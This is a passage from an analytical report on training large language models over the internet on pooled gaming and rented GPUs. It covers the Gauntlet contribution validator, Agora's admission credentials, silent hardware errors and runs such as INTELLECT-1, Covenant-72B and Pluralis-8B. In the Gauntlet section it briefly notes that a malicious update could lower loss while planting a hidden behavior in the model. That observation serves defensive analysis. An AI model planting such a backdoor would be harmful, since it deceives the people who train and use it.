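Departures alone wouldn't bring a coalition near that threshold. At the Pluralis rate, only about 0.05% of cards would leave during a 150-second averaging round (our calculation). Slow or unstable home connections are the greater risk. Snewin reports that some machines in Node0 managed to average with only 10% of their peers.

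### Checking contributions by their effect on the model

A dishonest participant could send plausible numbers without doing the work, especially if the project pays for contributions. The most developed defense in use is Gauntlet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with a 1.2-billion-parameter model that anyone could help train.

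In Gauntlet, a program called a validator tries out individual updates on the model. For an update Δ from one participant, it calculates:

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here L is the loss on a small sample of text, θ is the current model, and β is a small step size. A useful update lowers the loss and gets a positive score. Scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the participants it tested together. It turns these rankings into a long-term rating for each participant, much as online games rate their players.

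A participant could still get a good score by copying someone else's update. To catch this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own portion of text. An honest update should improve the model more on that text than on a random sample, but a copied update should not. The validator keeps a running average of which text benefits more and multiplies it by the participant's rating, so persistent copying brings the combined score close to zero.

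The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group, looking for late or badly formatted updates and comparing a few of each participant's parameters with its own. Every failed check cuts the participant's running average by a quarter. Only the highest-rated updates go into the model. The software first scales them so that one huge update can't dominate, then combines them with equal weight.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) used Gauntlet when training the much larger model of that name, with room for 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and 16.9 of those went into the model. The extra participants could quickly replace any that dropped out, but about 31% of submitted updates went unused (our calculation). Because participation was low, the run needed more steps to get through its planned text, so the team held the learning rate constant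 for 13,500 steps in the middle.

Covenant-72B reached competitive benchmark scores with open participation. This is good evidence that Gauntlet can cope with ordinary faults and some cheating for money, but weaker evidence that it can cope with sabotage. The simulations in the 2025 paper covered only a participant that trained on twice as much text and one that had fallen three rounds behind. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that some malicious behavior could go undetected, and that a harmful update could enter the model once before its sender's score fell. For example, an update could lower the average loss and still teach the model a hidden behavior.

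Gauntlet would also be harder to use with gaming cards. Each Covenant participant had at least eight data-center GPUs and submitted an update for the whole model. If one replica were spread over 50 or 100 homes, a bad score wouldn't show which card was at fault. Finding the faulty card would require methods that check individual pipeline stages, such as the one in *SENTINEL*.

Validators would also need much more capacity. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, they tested five participants per round. At that rate, they would test each of 580 fifty-card replicas about once a week, and most of a replica's original cards would have left by then. Each validator would need hardware that could run the full 290-billion-parameter model (our calculation).

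### Controlling who can join

Before a machine joins, Agora's central service, the Authorizer, checks its memory, its connection, whether other machines can reach it, and whether it is running unmodified software. The Authorizer then issues a digitally signed credential that contains the machine's identity, its public key and an expiry date.

When two machines connect, each checks the signature on the other's credential. Each must also sign a message with the private key that matches its credential, so a stolen copy of the credential is useless without the key. Neither step requires contacting the Authorizer. If a machine misbehaves, the operators can exclude it by refusing to renew its credential.

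These checks establish a machine's identity but not whether its results are correct. Snewin describes the similar software check in Node0 as weak verification and says Pluralis should eventually add checks on the work itself. Avraham and colleagues tested Agora with machines that hung or quit, but not with machines that sent plausible wrong values. Agora combines parameters by weighted average, so a large enough error from one machine would reach all the others in its stage.

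### Silent hardware errors

Machines run by honest participants can send wrong results too. A defective chip sometimes miscalculates without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of the 419 Llama 3 interruptions to it. Google estimated that silent data corruption affected Gemini training every week or two, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). If gaming cards caused these interruptions at the same rate per GPU as in the Llama 3 run, a coalition of 29,000 would have one about every five days (our calculation).

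These errors can be hard to see in the loss. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared faulty data-center machines with healthy ones and found that the loss stayed similar while the parameters drifted from their correct values. Other errors are enormous. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Averaging such a value with 289 normal ones would still leave an error of about 34,000 (our calculation).

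All these rates come from data-center hardware, so they give little indication of how often gaming cards make such errors. The rate for gaming cards could well be higher, because many run without error-correcting memory, which detects and repairs flipped bits in stored data. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that silent corruption can bypass even error correction, and that faults injected on a single GPU could seriously disrupt the training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

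Finding a faulty machine is slow even in a data center. On a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. Meta now looks for such servers by running the same short training job on many machines and comparing the results, which should match exactly. A coalition could do the same, but it would probably have to compare each card with others of the same model, because different card models can round numbers differently.

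## What INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B demonstrate

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are the best-documented large models trained over the internet. Both runs handled slow links, separate replicas, and machines joining and leaving. But every participant supplied at least one server with eight data-center GPUs, so none had to train on a gaming PC.

### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in October and November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first 10-billion-parameter language model trained collaboratively across the globe. Training used 1 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Thirty companies and individuals provided the hardware, in up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia. The run began with 4 nodes and grew to 14, each with eight H100s, for a peak of 112 GPUs.

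Each node held a complete copy of the model and trained it using DiLoCo. The node took 100 inner steps in about 38 minutes, then exchanged its changes with the others as 8-bit numbers. The nodes passed this data around a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the exchange. Links carried between 500 Mbit/s and 4 Gbit/s, and fast ones sometimes slowed for no apparent reason. The software therefore kept measuring the links and arranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible.

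| Location of nodes | Median exchange time | Compute utilization | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange between nodes | none | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Three continents | 469 s | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The MFU column is the 43.3% baseline multiplied by compute utilization. Using 83% instead of 36% in the card-count formula would give less than half the GPUs the run needed. The medians leave out the effect of unusually slow exchanges. Jaghouar and colleagues report an average of about 10 minutes for worldwide exchanges, which would lower compute utilization to 79% (our calculation).

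On home connections, even these servers' H100s would have spent more than half of their time waiting (our calculation). Each of the 14 nodes had to send about 149 Gbit per exchange, which takes 41 minutes at 60 Mbit/s.

The peak of 112 GPUs overstates the size of the run. At 36% MFU, 112 H100s would have finished in about 17 days. The run took 42 days because it had fewer nodes for much of the time and sometimes paused, so its average pace was that of about 46 H100s (our calculation).

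Some of the pauses were for adding nodes, which Prime Intellect did every few days. It stopped all training for 30 to 60 minutes while the new node downloaded the model. Letting the other nodes continue also worked, but the new node's loss jumped slightly in its first steps, so the team chose the safer method. When 4 of 12 nodes disappeared at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model. A coalition of 29,000 gaming cards that needed a replacement every ten seconds couldn't pause training for each one.

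The run's main weakness as evidence is that Prime Intellect didn't train the same model on the same text in a single data center for comparison, so nobody knows how much exchanging updates 100 times less often reduced the model's quality. Jaghouar and colleagues call the benchmark results strong evidence that DiLoCo scales to 10 billion parameters, but they could only compare the model with others trained on different data with different settings.

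The closest comparisons for INTELLECT-1 are LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which Meta released in 2023. All three were trained on the same number of tokens, and INTELLECT-1 is between the other two in size. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions where guessing scores 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%, against 35.1% for LLaMA-7B and 46.9% for LLaMA-13B. It also scored between them on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a text, it scored 72.3%, lower than both. These results are compatible with a moderate loss of quality from training separately, but differences in data could explain them just as well.

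Epoch AI estimated from the benchmark scores that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Alibaba model from around the same time that took a similar amount of compute. This makes it unlikely that training over the internet caused a very large loss of efficiency. Prime Intellect's fine-tuned version scored higher, with 49.9% on MMLU, but it had also learned from the outputs of Llama 3.1 405B, so its scores are weak evidence about the internet run.

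Decoupled DiLoCo later provided the controlled comparisons that INTELLECT-1 lacked. Google DeepMind (2026) also used that method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. But those links connected data centers and were at least 30 times faster than a typical home upload.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI published Covenant-72B in March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. We calculate that training used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Prime Intellect approved INTELLECT-1's participants in advance, whereas anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computation.

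Suitable hardware meant at least eight B200s, the generation of Nvidia data-center GPUs after the H100. Lidin and colleagues report that Gauntlet accepted updates from an average of 16.9 participants per round, out of a pool of at least 70. The pool may have been larger because they counted network identities, which can pass from one participant to another.

Each participant held a complete replica of the model and trained it with SparseLoCo. It ran 30 inner steps in a 20-minute window, then uploaded its compressed changes to cloud storage. The others downloaded them from there, so participants never had to connect directly. According to Lidin and colleagues, the rest of each round took 70 seconds on average, with each node limited to 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up. Compute utilization was therefore 94.5%, even though the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

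At those connection speeds, exchanging updates would take much longer than reported. At the compression ratio Lidin and colleagues report, one participant's update is about 16 Gbit, which takes 145 seconds to upload at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading 19 other updates at 500 Mbit/s takes another 10 minutes. Each round would then spend over 12 minutes on communication, reducing compute utilization to about 62%. If the limits applied to each of a server's eight GPUs, the exchange would take about a minute and a half, much closer to the reported time (our calculation). Communication didn't stall the run in either case, but 94.5% utilization probably required connections of several gigabits a second, which few homes have.

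The GPUs also ran well below their rated speed, despite high compute utilization. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round. For eight B200s with a rated 16-bit speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, that implies an MFU of about 23%. If we include the GPUs whose updates were rejected, only about 16% of the total rated speed contributed to the final model (our calculation).

The run took about 6,190 rounds. At just over 21 minutes each, they would last 91 days, which implies an average speed of about 6 × 10^16 useful FLOP/s (our calculation). Epoch AI's estimate for the same network in December 2025 was 15 times as high, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that speed, the run would have taken less than a week. Epoch AI's figure is close to the rated 8-bit speed of the roughly 195 B200s that took part on average, so it may reflect the hardware's theoretical maximum.

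### How good the Covenant model is

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B alongside two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023, and K2, an open model from the LLM360 project. They also tested INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B, a Nous Research model trained over the internet. The scores are percentages. The prompts included no worked examples, which is why INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here than in Prime Intellect's own test. We calculated the compute row with the 6-FLOP rule.

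| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72B | 65B | 70B | 10B | 40B |
| Tokens | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T | 1T | 1.2T |
| Compute (10^23 FLOP) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 | 55.8 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
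| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 | 76.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 | 35.2 |

Covenant-72B beats K2 on the first three benchmarks and trails it on the other four. It beats LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven, using 57% as much compute. This is a good result for a model trained by strangers over the internet, and much better than INTELLECT-1's.

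However, it doesn't establish that internet training was as efficient as training in a data center. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are "not fully controlled", since the models differ in data, tokenizers, training methods and number of tokens. Covenant-72B had the advantage of a filtered web dataset from 2024, which didn't exist when Meta trained LLaMA-2. Lidin and colleagues suspect that data and training methods also explain the benchmarks where their model lags, but they didn't train a centralized copy to test this.

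The model gained its lead on MMLU during the last 1.3% of the training tokens, a final phase that used selected text including instructions, math and code. Its score rose from 62.5%, below both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, to 67.1%. Four of the other six scores fell slightly.

K2's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, which allowed a somewhat closer comparison. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, a progress report from the Covenant team, compared an early version of Covenant-72B with K2 at similar stages and found it on target. That is some evidence against a severe loss of efficiency, though the data and methods still differed. When the loss and several other measures stopped improving later in the run, the team reduced the outer step to 65% of its earlier size, which helped.

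The model is old-fashioned by 2026 standards, though Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024. The fine-tuned chat version had mixed results compared with K2's chat version. It scored 26.3% to K2's 19.1% on competition math problems, but 63.9% to K2's 79.0% on simpler word problems.

### Consilience 40B and the search for a larger run

Before Covenant-72B, the largest internet pretraining run was Consilience 40B. Nous Research trained it on its Psyche network, with approved participants exchanging compressed updates at every step. It used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on every benchmark in the table, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing. Nobody has isolated the cause, but the result shows that an internet run can use a lot of compute without producing a good model.

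Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says the run verified that training at this scale was possible over internet bandwidth, and that the company would now concentrate on quality. Nous then trained Hermes 4.3 twice, once over Psyche and once in a conventional cluster, to check its method on a production model. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the training over Psyche as stable, with 24 nodes processing 144,000 tokens a second. But Hermes 4.3 builds on an existing model, so this was not another pretraining run.

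No internet pretraining run with more compute than Covenant-72B appears to have finished by December 2026, though several projects advertise larger models. Macrocosmos's Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, but the company stopped training it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of cost. By our calculation, that run used about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or one seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. The blockchain company 0G promotes a 107-billion-parameter system called DiLoCoX, but 0G's own comparison with Covenant-72B lists DiLoCoX as a general training framework, not a single training run.

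Covenant AI has since left Bittensor. The part of the network that had hosted its run was renamed Teutonic and announced a trillion-parameter run, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The model Teutonic finished that summer, however, has 8.6 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports an average of 62.3% for this model on 11 benchmarks, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B.

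Teutonic-I, however, came from a contest rather than a pooled run. Participants downloaded the best model so far, trained it further on whatever hardware they had, and submitted the result. If it was clearly better, it became the new starting point. The contest produced 203 such winners in 70 days, but it didn't combine updates from many machines, so it doesn't test what pooled gaming GPUs would have to do. greyAll published a 110-billion-parameter starting point for Teutonic-I's successor, with random, untrained weights, in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*.

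### Why these runs don't show that gaming cards would work

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are strong evidence that data parallelism works over the internet at up to 5 × 10^23 FLOP when each participant can hold a whole replica of the model. The replicas exchanged updates over the internet only every 20 to 40 minutes, and all communication more frequent than that stayed inside a server.

In both runs, the GPUs inside each server exchanged large amounts of data. Each GPU stored a share of its server's replica and fetched the rest of each layer's parameters from its neighbors when it needed them. A Covenant inner step took about 40 seconds. If each GPU fetched the 16-bit parameters once for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, then sent out its gradients, it exchanged about 380 GB per step. At 60 Mbit/s, that would take 14 hours (our calculation), so eight gaming cards in eight homes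 can't replace a Covenant server by running the same software.

Memory is the other obstacle. At 16 bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B's training state takes up about 1.16 terabytes. Eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes, which was tight enough that the software moved SparseLoCo's store of unsent changes to main memory while the GPUs computed. The same training state would fill 49 RTX 4090s. INTELLECT-1's would fill 7, although it fit easily in the 640 gigabytes of an eight-H100 server (our calculation).

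Computing speed is a much smaller problem. By our calculation, about 340 RTX 4090s would match Covenant-72B's average pace if each delivered the 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s measured in single-computer training. The cards would have to work in chains, passing activations from home to home, which neither run attempted.

Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, makes a related criticism from inside the field. When every participant holds the whole model, the memory of the smallest permitted machine limits the model's size. Renting a Covenant-class server costs about $50 an hour, so few people could join a run that was formally open to anyone. Orion split each replica across 16 separately located A100s, an older data-center GPU, at $1.25 an hour each. This lowered the cost of joining, but by our calculation a dollar bought about the same amount of useful computation in both runs. Orion's GPUs still had far more memory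 (80 GB each) and faster uploads (a median of 856 Mbit/s) than a typical gaming PC.

Holding whole replicas also made dropouts easier to handle. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that data parallelism suits a changing group of machines because every node does the same job and can take any place in the exchange, an advantage that a chain of gaming cards lacks.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 21 times as much compute as Covenant-72B used, and one of 10^26 about 210 times as much. At Covenant-72B's average pace, those runs would last about 5 and 52 years. To reach 10^25 in 100 days, the project would need about 290 servers of the same kind, with 2,300 B200s in total, not counting any further efficiency lost by adding replicas (our calculation).

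Each replica would also need more hardware. The 4.6 terabytes of training state for the 290-billion-parameter example would fill at least four Covenant servers, which would need fast links to each other. Grouping the available servers in fours would give about 70 replicas (our calculation), around four times as many as contributed to an average Covenant round. Gaming cards would form 290 to 580 replicas, and neither run provides evidence about statistical efficiency with that many.

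## What runs on consumer cards demonstrate

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both needed servers that could hold a full copy of the model. Cards with less memory can take part if each holds only a piece of the model. Epoch AI associates this approach mainly with Pluralis Research. The company's Pluralis-8B run in 2026 appears to be the largest test so far of pretraining a language model on consumer cards over the internet, but we estimate that gaming cards did at most about a sixth of the work.

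### Earlier volunteer runs

Forty volunteers pooled their hardware to train sahajBERT, a Bengali language model, using DeDLOC, a system introduced in *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov et al., 2021). Every device held the whole model and processed text at its own pace. When the group had processed enough text for one batch, the devices averaged their gradients and all made the same update.

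This is the same calculation as large-batch training in a data center. At each step, the loss was almost identical to the loss in a run on eight V100s, an older data-center GPU. The volunteers' run took eight days and was 1.8 times as fast as the V100 run. On two tests of Bengali, sahajBERT came close to or beat XLM-R, a much larger multilingual model trained on 500 data-center GPUs.

The volunteers who trained sahajBERT used 91 devices, with about 15 to 35 active at a time, and the organizers added 16 cloud GPUs. Some of the volunteers' devices were cloud machines rather than home computers, because the organizers gave them instructions for using free cloud services. Each volunteer device sent and received about 7 GB an hour, or 15 Mbit/s (our calculation), which most home connections can carry. Traffic was this low because the model had only 17 million parameters, which all its layers shared.

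In September 2025, Pluralis trained Node0-7.5B, a model more than 400 times larger. It divided the model into pipeline stages and compressed the activations with subspace networks. Snewin reports that more than 1,700 consumer GPUs took part, with 303 active participants, and that many had connections slower than 100 Mbit/s. Each machine needed at least 16 GB of card memory and 32 GB of main memory, according to *Pluralis node*, a guide from the GPU rental company OctaSpace. Many gaming PCs meet those requirements.

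Node0 was very slow for a run with 1,700 cards. It processed 36.6 billion tokens in over three weeks, or at most 20,000 tokens a second. Five RTX 4090s could match that if each trained a model of this size in a single computer (our calculation). The 1,700 cards probably weren't all online together, and most participants contributed little. Only 78 participants did more than 10^18 FLOP each, which would take one RTX 4090 about an hour and a half at the same single-computer speed (our calculation).

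One cause was that the cards in each stage had to exchange compressed gradients at every step and wait for the exchange to finish. Avraham and colleagues identify this waiting as the main bottleneck, so Pluralis switched to sparse averaging in the background for its next run. Node0's loss tracked that of a centralized baseline and reached 2.75, but the model trained on only about five tokens per parameter (our calculation), so the run tested the system but didn't produce a fully trained model.

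### How Pluralis-8B ran

Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B for 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026. The model has 8.6 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of filtered web text, or 58 tokens per parameter. *What is Agora?*, Pluralis Research's summary of its runs, gives 531.8 billion tokens. Avraham and colleagues measured the training compute at 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, about half of INTELLECT-1's. The 6-FLOP rule gives a lower figure, 2.6 × 10^22, mainly because it leaves out the computation that relates tokens to earlier ones (our calculation).

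The model's 32 layers formed seven pipeline stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, while contributors could join the five in the middle. The table shows how the stages performed between steps 20,000 and 30,000, when the run was fastest. Rated speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic.

| | First stage | Five middle stages | Last stage | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 4 each | 6 | 32 |
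| Pluralis cards | 8 | 4 each | 16 | 44 |
| Contributor cards | none | about 12 each | none | about 60 |
| Total rated speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 4,030 | 27,658 | 8,061 | 39,749 |
| GPU utilization | 87% | 42–50% | 81% | 54% |
| MFU | 39% | 19–22% | 36% | 24% |

We estimate from the size of the averaging messages that each contributor's card held about 900 million parameters. Adam's averages and the master copy stayed in main memory. In the 290-billion-parameter example, a card would have to hold three to six times as many parameters.

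The run settled at about 170,000 tokens a second, more than eight times Node0's pace with far fewer cards. Per unit of rated speed, it processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional run of Llama 3.1 8B on H100s. This is a good result for machines spread across the internet, but it doesn't account for any reduction in how much the model learned from each token.

Cards in the middle stages performed much worse than the average for the whole run. Their rated speed averaged about 350 trillion FLOP/s, but they delivered about 70 trillion useful FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 has less than half that rated speed, yet it delivers 110 trillion when training in 16-bit inside a single computer (our calculation).

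The network explains part of this gap. On a typical middle-stage card, communication took about half as long as computing, so most of it could happen while the card was computing. But on fast cards with slow connections, communication took roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long as computing.

Some of the idle time was deliberate, because Pluralis kept spare cards in the middle stages to cover departures. The last stage, which has to compute a probability for every possible next token, was the slowest and limited the speed of the others. Adding cards there would have raised throughput, but Avraham and colleagues expected the extra copies of that stage to drift further apart and slow learning by more than the added throughput would make up for. A better-balanced pipeline might therefore get more than 20% MFU from its contributors' cards.

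### Who the contributors were

Only Pluralis's own machines took part in the first 5,000 steps, or about 42 billion tokens (our calculation). Contributors then connected 330 different machines. Pluralis allowed at most 60 at a time, and the run reached that cap within two days of admitting the first contributor.

More people wanted to join than the cap allowed. Computers at 612 internet addresses tried to join, and Pluralis admitted 208 of them at least once. It rejected 99.98% of their 3.3 million requests, mostly because the run was full. There were so many requests because computers kept retrying; only tens of them were trying to join on a typical day. Those that got in waited a median of 5.8 hours, and those that never did stopped trying after a median of 8 minutes.

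Of the contributed machines, 55% had RTX 4090s or 5090s, 22% had the L40S (a data-center card), and 23% had workstation cards (the RTX 6000 Ada or the RTX PRO 6000). Pluralis excluded more powerful data-center GPUs to show that the system could work without them.

The 55% figure overstates the share of gaming cards in the hardware at any one time. Between late May and late June, the share of connected machines with an RTX 4090 or 5090 fell from about 49% to 40%, and the L40S became the most common card. By the end, the connected cards averaged about 50 GB of memory (our calculation), while gaming cards have at most 32 GB.

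The entry requirements also excluded most gaming PCs. Besides the 200 Mbit/s connection and short delay mentioned earlier, Pluralis Research's *Requirements* asks for:

- a card with at least 24 GB of memory
- 80 GB of main memory for each card
- a location in North America
- a network port that other machines can reach, which at home usually means changing the router's settings.

The main-memory requirement is especially restrictive because even high-end gaming computers have only about 54 GB available. The median contributor had 504 GB, which is normal for a server, and the median download speed was 703 Mbit/s. We infer from this that at least half of the machines were probably servers or large workstations, many of them rented.

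Even the gaming cards in the Pluralis Research run weren't necessarily in gamers' homes. The company's *Setup Guides* advises anyone without a suitable card to rent one from a cloud company, and lists the RTX 4090 as the cheapest choice on three rental services. Pluralis describes its runs as a mix of consumer GPUs at home, cloud machines and small operators' rental GPUs.

Home computers did take part, but the run is weak evidence about what thousands of ordinary ones could do. Node0 had more typical requirements and far more machines, and it was much slower. The speed difference reflects both better software and better hardware, and their effects are hard to separate.

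### How much of the work Pluralis did

Pluralis supplied 44 of the roughly 104 cards. It also calculated all the averages that kept copies of each stage in sync. Data passed between stages through its central trainer programs, which need no GPU and numbered 745 at the peak.

We estimate that Pluralis supplied about 56% of the rated computing speed. Its cards in the first and last stages were rated at an average of 504 trillion FLOP/s, the rating Avraham and colleagues give for the RTX PRO 6000. If its 20 cards in the middle stages were the same model, the company supplied about 22,200 trillion of the total 39,749 trillion FLOP/s. The remainder averages about 290 trillion FLOP/s per contributor, which fits the mix of cards they brought.

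Pluralis's share of the useful work was larger, because the first and last stages had a much higher MFU. Multiplying each stage's rated speed by its MFU puts that share at about 65%, assuming Pluralis's middle-stage cards ran at the same MFU as the contributors' cards. Pluralis's cards had better connections, so the true figure is probably higher.

Contributors therefore did about 35% of the useful work. If RTX 4090s and 5090s contributed in proportion to their numbers, they did 14% to 17% of the total (our calculation). Their actual share is probably lower, because two non-consumer cards processed the most text. The L40S averaged 108 small batches a minute and the RTX PRO 6000 averaged 95, compared with about 80 across all contributors. Network delays partly explain the difference, since contributors with longer delays were mostly using consumer cards.

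Pluralis Research supplied an even larger share of the rated speed when the run opened to the public, 92% according to an early snapshot of its dashboard. That share fell as contributors filled the 60 places.

Contributors' cards successfully trained the middle of the model for five weeks, but the stages that had to be most reliable ran on stable, well-connected machines, so the run is limited evidence of what a coalition of gamers could do. A coalition could also rent a few such machines, which may be sensible even if gamers do most of the work. At a much larger scale, the organizers would need to rent far more hardware or trust volunteers with those stages too.

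The run also tested only 8 to 16 copies of each stage, far fewer than the example model would need.

### What the loss curves measure

The public run's training loss reached 2.41 after 60,000 steps. For comparison, Avraham and colleagues trained the same model on the same data for 27,000 steps in a cluster of identical, reliable machines. Over those steps, the cluster run's loss was slightly lower than the public run's.

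The reference run used the same compression and infrequent averaging, so the small gap between the curves reflects only unequal hardware, failed exchanges, and machines joining and leaving. This is evidence that a system can tolerate those problems, but small-model experiments suggest that compression and infrequent averaging could harm training much more.

Avraham and colleagues came closest to testing compression directly in an experiment on a 1-billion-parameter model. They compared two ways of building subspace compression into the model, each at about 51-fold compression. One projects full-size matrices back into the subspace after every update, while the other stores the matrices in a smaller form that can't leave the subspace. After about 10,000 steps, both loss curves coincided with that of a centralized reference run.

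That result is strong evidence that compression is harmless only if the reference model was trained without it, and Avraham and colleagues don't say whether it was. They describe the reference only as a centralized data-parallel run. That run did use sparse averaging, so the experiment also can't show how sparse averaging affects performance. The experiment does show that the second method works as well as the first. The second method also reduces the memory that the middle stages need by about 35%, and Pluralis used it for Pluralis-8B.

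Snewin mentions that a group outside Pluralis replicated subspace networks at 1 billion parameters. That is encouraging, but the independent tests described earlier found a substantial loss of quality at similar and smaller sizes. A fair test at 8 billion parameters would compare Pluralis-8B with an ordinary model trained on the same text with the same compute.

Pluralis-8B also stopped early, after 60,000 of the 154,900 steps in its learning-rate schedule. The full schedule was long enough for one pass through the dataset's 1.3 trillion tokens. At 170,000 tokens a second, the remaining steps would have taken another 54 days (our calculation).

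Stopping early makes the final loss harder to interpret. Training usually ends with a low learning rate, which reduces the loss. By our calculation, Pluralis-8B's learning rate was still at about 63% of its peak when the run stopped. With a schedule designed to end at 500 billion tokens, the same compute would probably have produced a better model. The run shows that the system can train steadily for 40 days, but it isn't an example of volunteers completing a full training schedule.

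### The 13-billion-parameter test

Pluralis Research trained a larger model, Pluralis-13B, in September 2026. The run covered only 62.4 billion tokens and used about 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP, a sixth of the compute used for Pluralis-8B (our calculation). Pluralis describes the run as a systems test of two software changes.

The first change removed the trainer programs, which had made data cross the internet twice between stages. Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture* describes the new version, in which cards in the first stage read the text themselves. Each card then uses the trainers' load-balancing rule to choose a card in the next stage and sends its activations directly to it.

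This removes one of the obstacles to longer chains, because each additional stage now adds fewer trips across the internet. The documentation's example layout has 13 stages, nearly twice as many as Pluralis-8B but far short of the 50 or more that the 290-billion-parameter model would need. The example uses H100s in the first stage and A100s in the last, and the cards in between include RTX 4090s and L40S cards.

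The second change replaced the shared directory, which in Pluralis-8B was spread across the participating machines, including those of contributors with slow connections. When contributors joined, reading or writing an entry took about nine or ten times as long as before. The number of writes per minute fell by about 60%, even though twice as many machines were taking part.

Avraham and colleagues had accepted these delays to keep the system decentralized. The new version stores the same information in a central database on Pluralis's servers. That should be faster and easier to scale, but it makes the run more dependent on one company.

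The documentation also says that cards average more often, exchanging 5% of their parameters every 5 steps instead of every 20. This addresses a problem from Pluralis-8B, where copies of a stage drifted apart slightly faster than their average moved. Avraham and colleagues had suggested that more frequent averaging could help. For a given step time, the change quadruples averaging traffic, which is a disadvantage on home connections.

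Pluralis Research's summary of the test gives no loss or throughput figures, so it is unclear how much these changes helped. As of late November 2026, the company listed no later run.

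## Cards, days and money for 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

About 29,000 RTX 4090s, running nonstop for 100 days at Pluralis-8B's MFU, would perform 10^25 FLOP. About 2,900 rented H100s could do the same work in that time for around $23 million. Gaming cards are unlikely to beat that price unless their owners donate the cards and the electricity. The card counts, energy use and costs below are our calculations, except where we name a source.

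### Filling in the formula

The card-count formula divides the training compute by what one card contributes over the whole run.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP |
| Duration | 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds |
| Rated 16-bit speed of an RTX 4090 | 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| MFU | 24% |
| Availability | 100% |
| Useful work per card over the run | 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Cards needed | 29,000 |

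A run of 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as many cards as one of 10^25, or about 290,000 RTX 4090s. That count is based on compute alone, and a single layer of the 910-billion-parameter model probably wouldn't fit in an RTX 4090's memory. With RTX 5090s at the same MFU, the counts are 23,000 for 10^25 FLOP and 230,000 for 10^26.

The 24% is the MFU of the whole Pluralis-8B run. The earlier estimate also came to 29,000 cards because cards that are online 80% of the time and run at 30% MFU do the same amount of work. The stages open to contributors ran at about 20%, and at that rate the project would need 35,000 cards. Even 20% could be optimistic for the example model, which has a much longer chain.

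The lowest defensible estimate is about 6,400 cards for 10^25 FLOP and 64,000 for 10^26. It assumes that every card runs as fast as the single RTX 4090 that Schultheis and Alistarh used to train a 7-billion-parameter model in 8-bit arithmetic. That card never had to wait for data from other homes, and no training run over the internet has come close to its speed per card.

Completing 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take at least 390,000 participants at the speed per active participant of Node0, the earlier Pluralis run.

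### Scaling up Pluralis-8B

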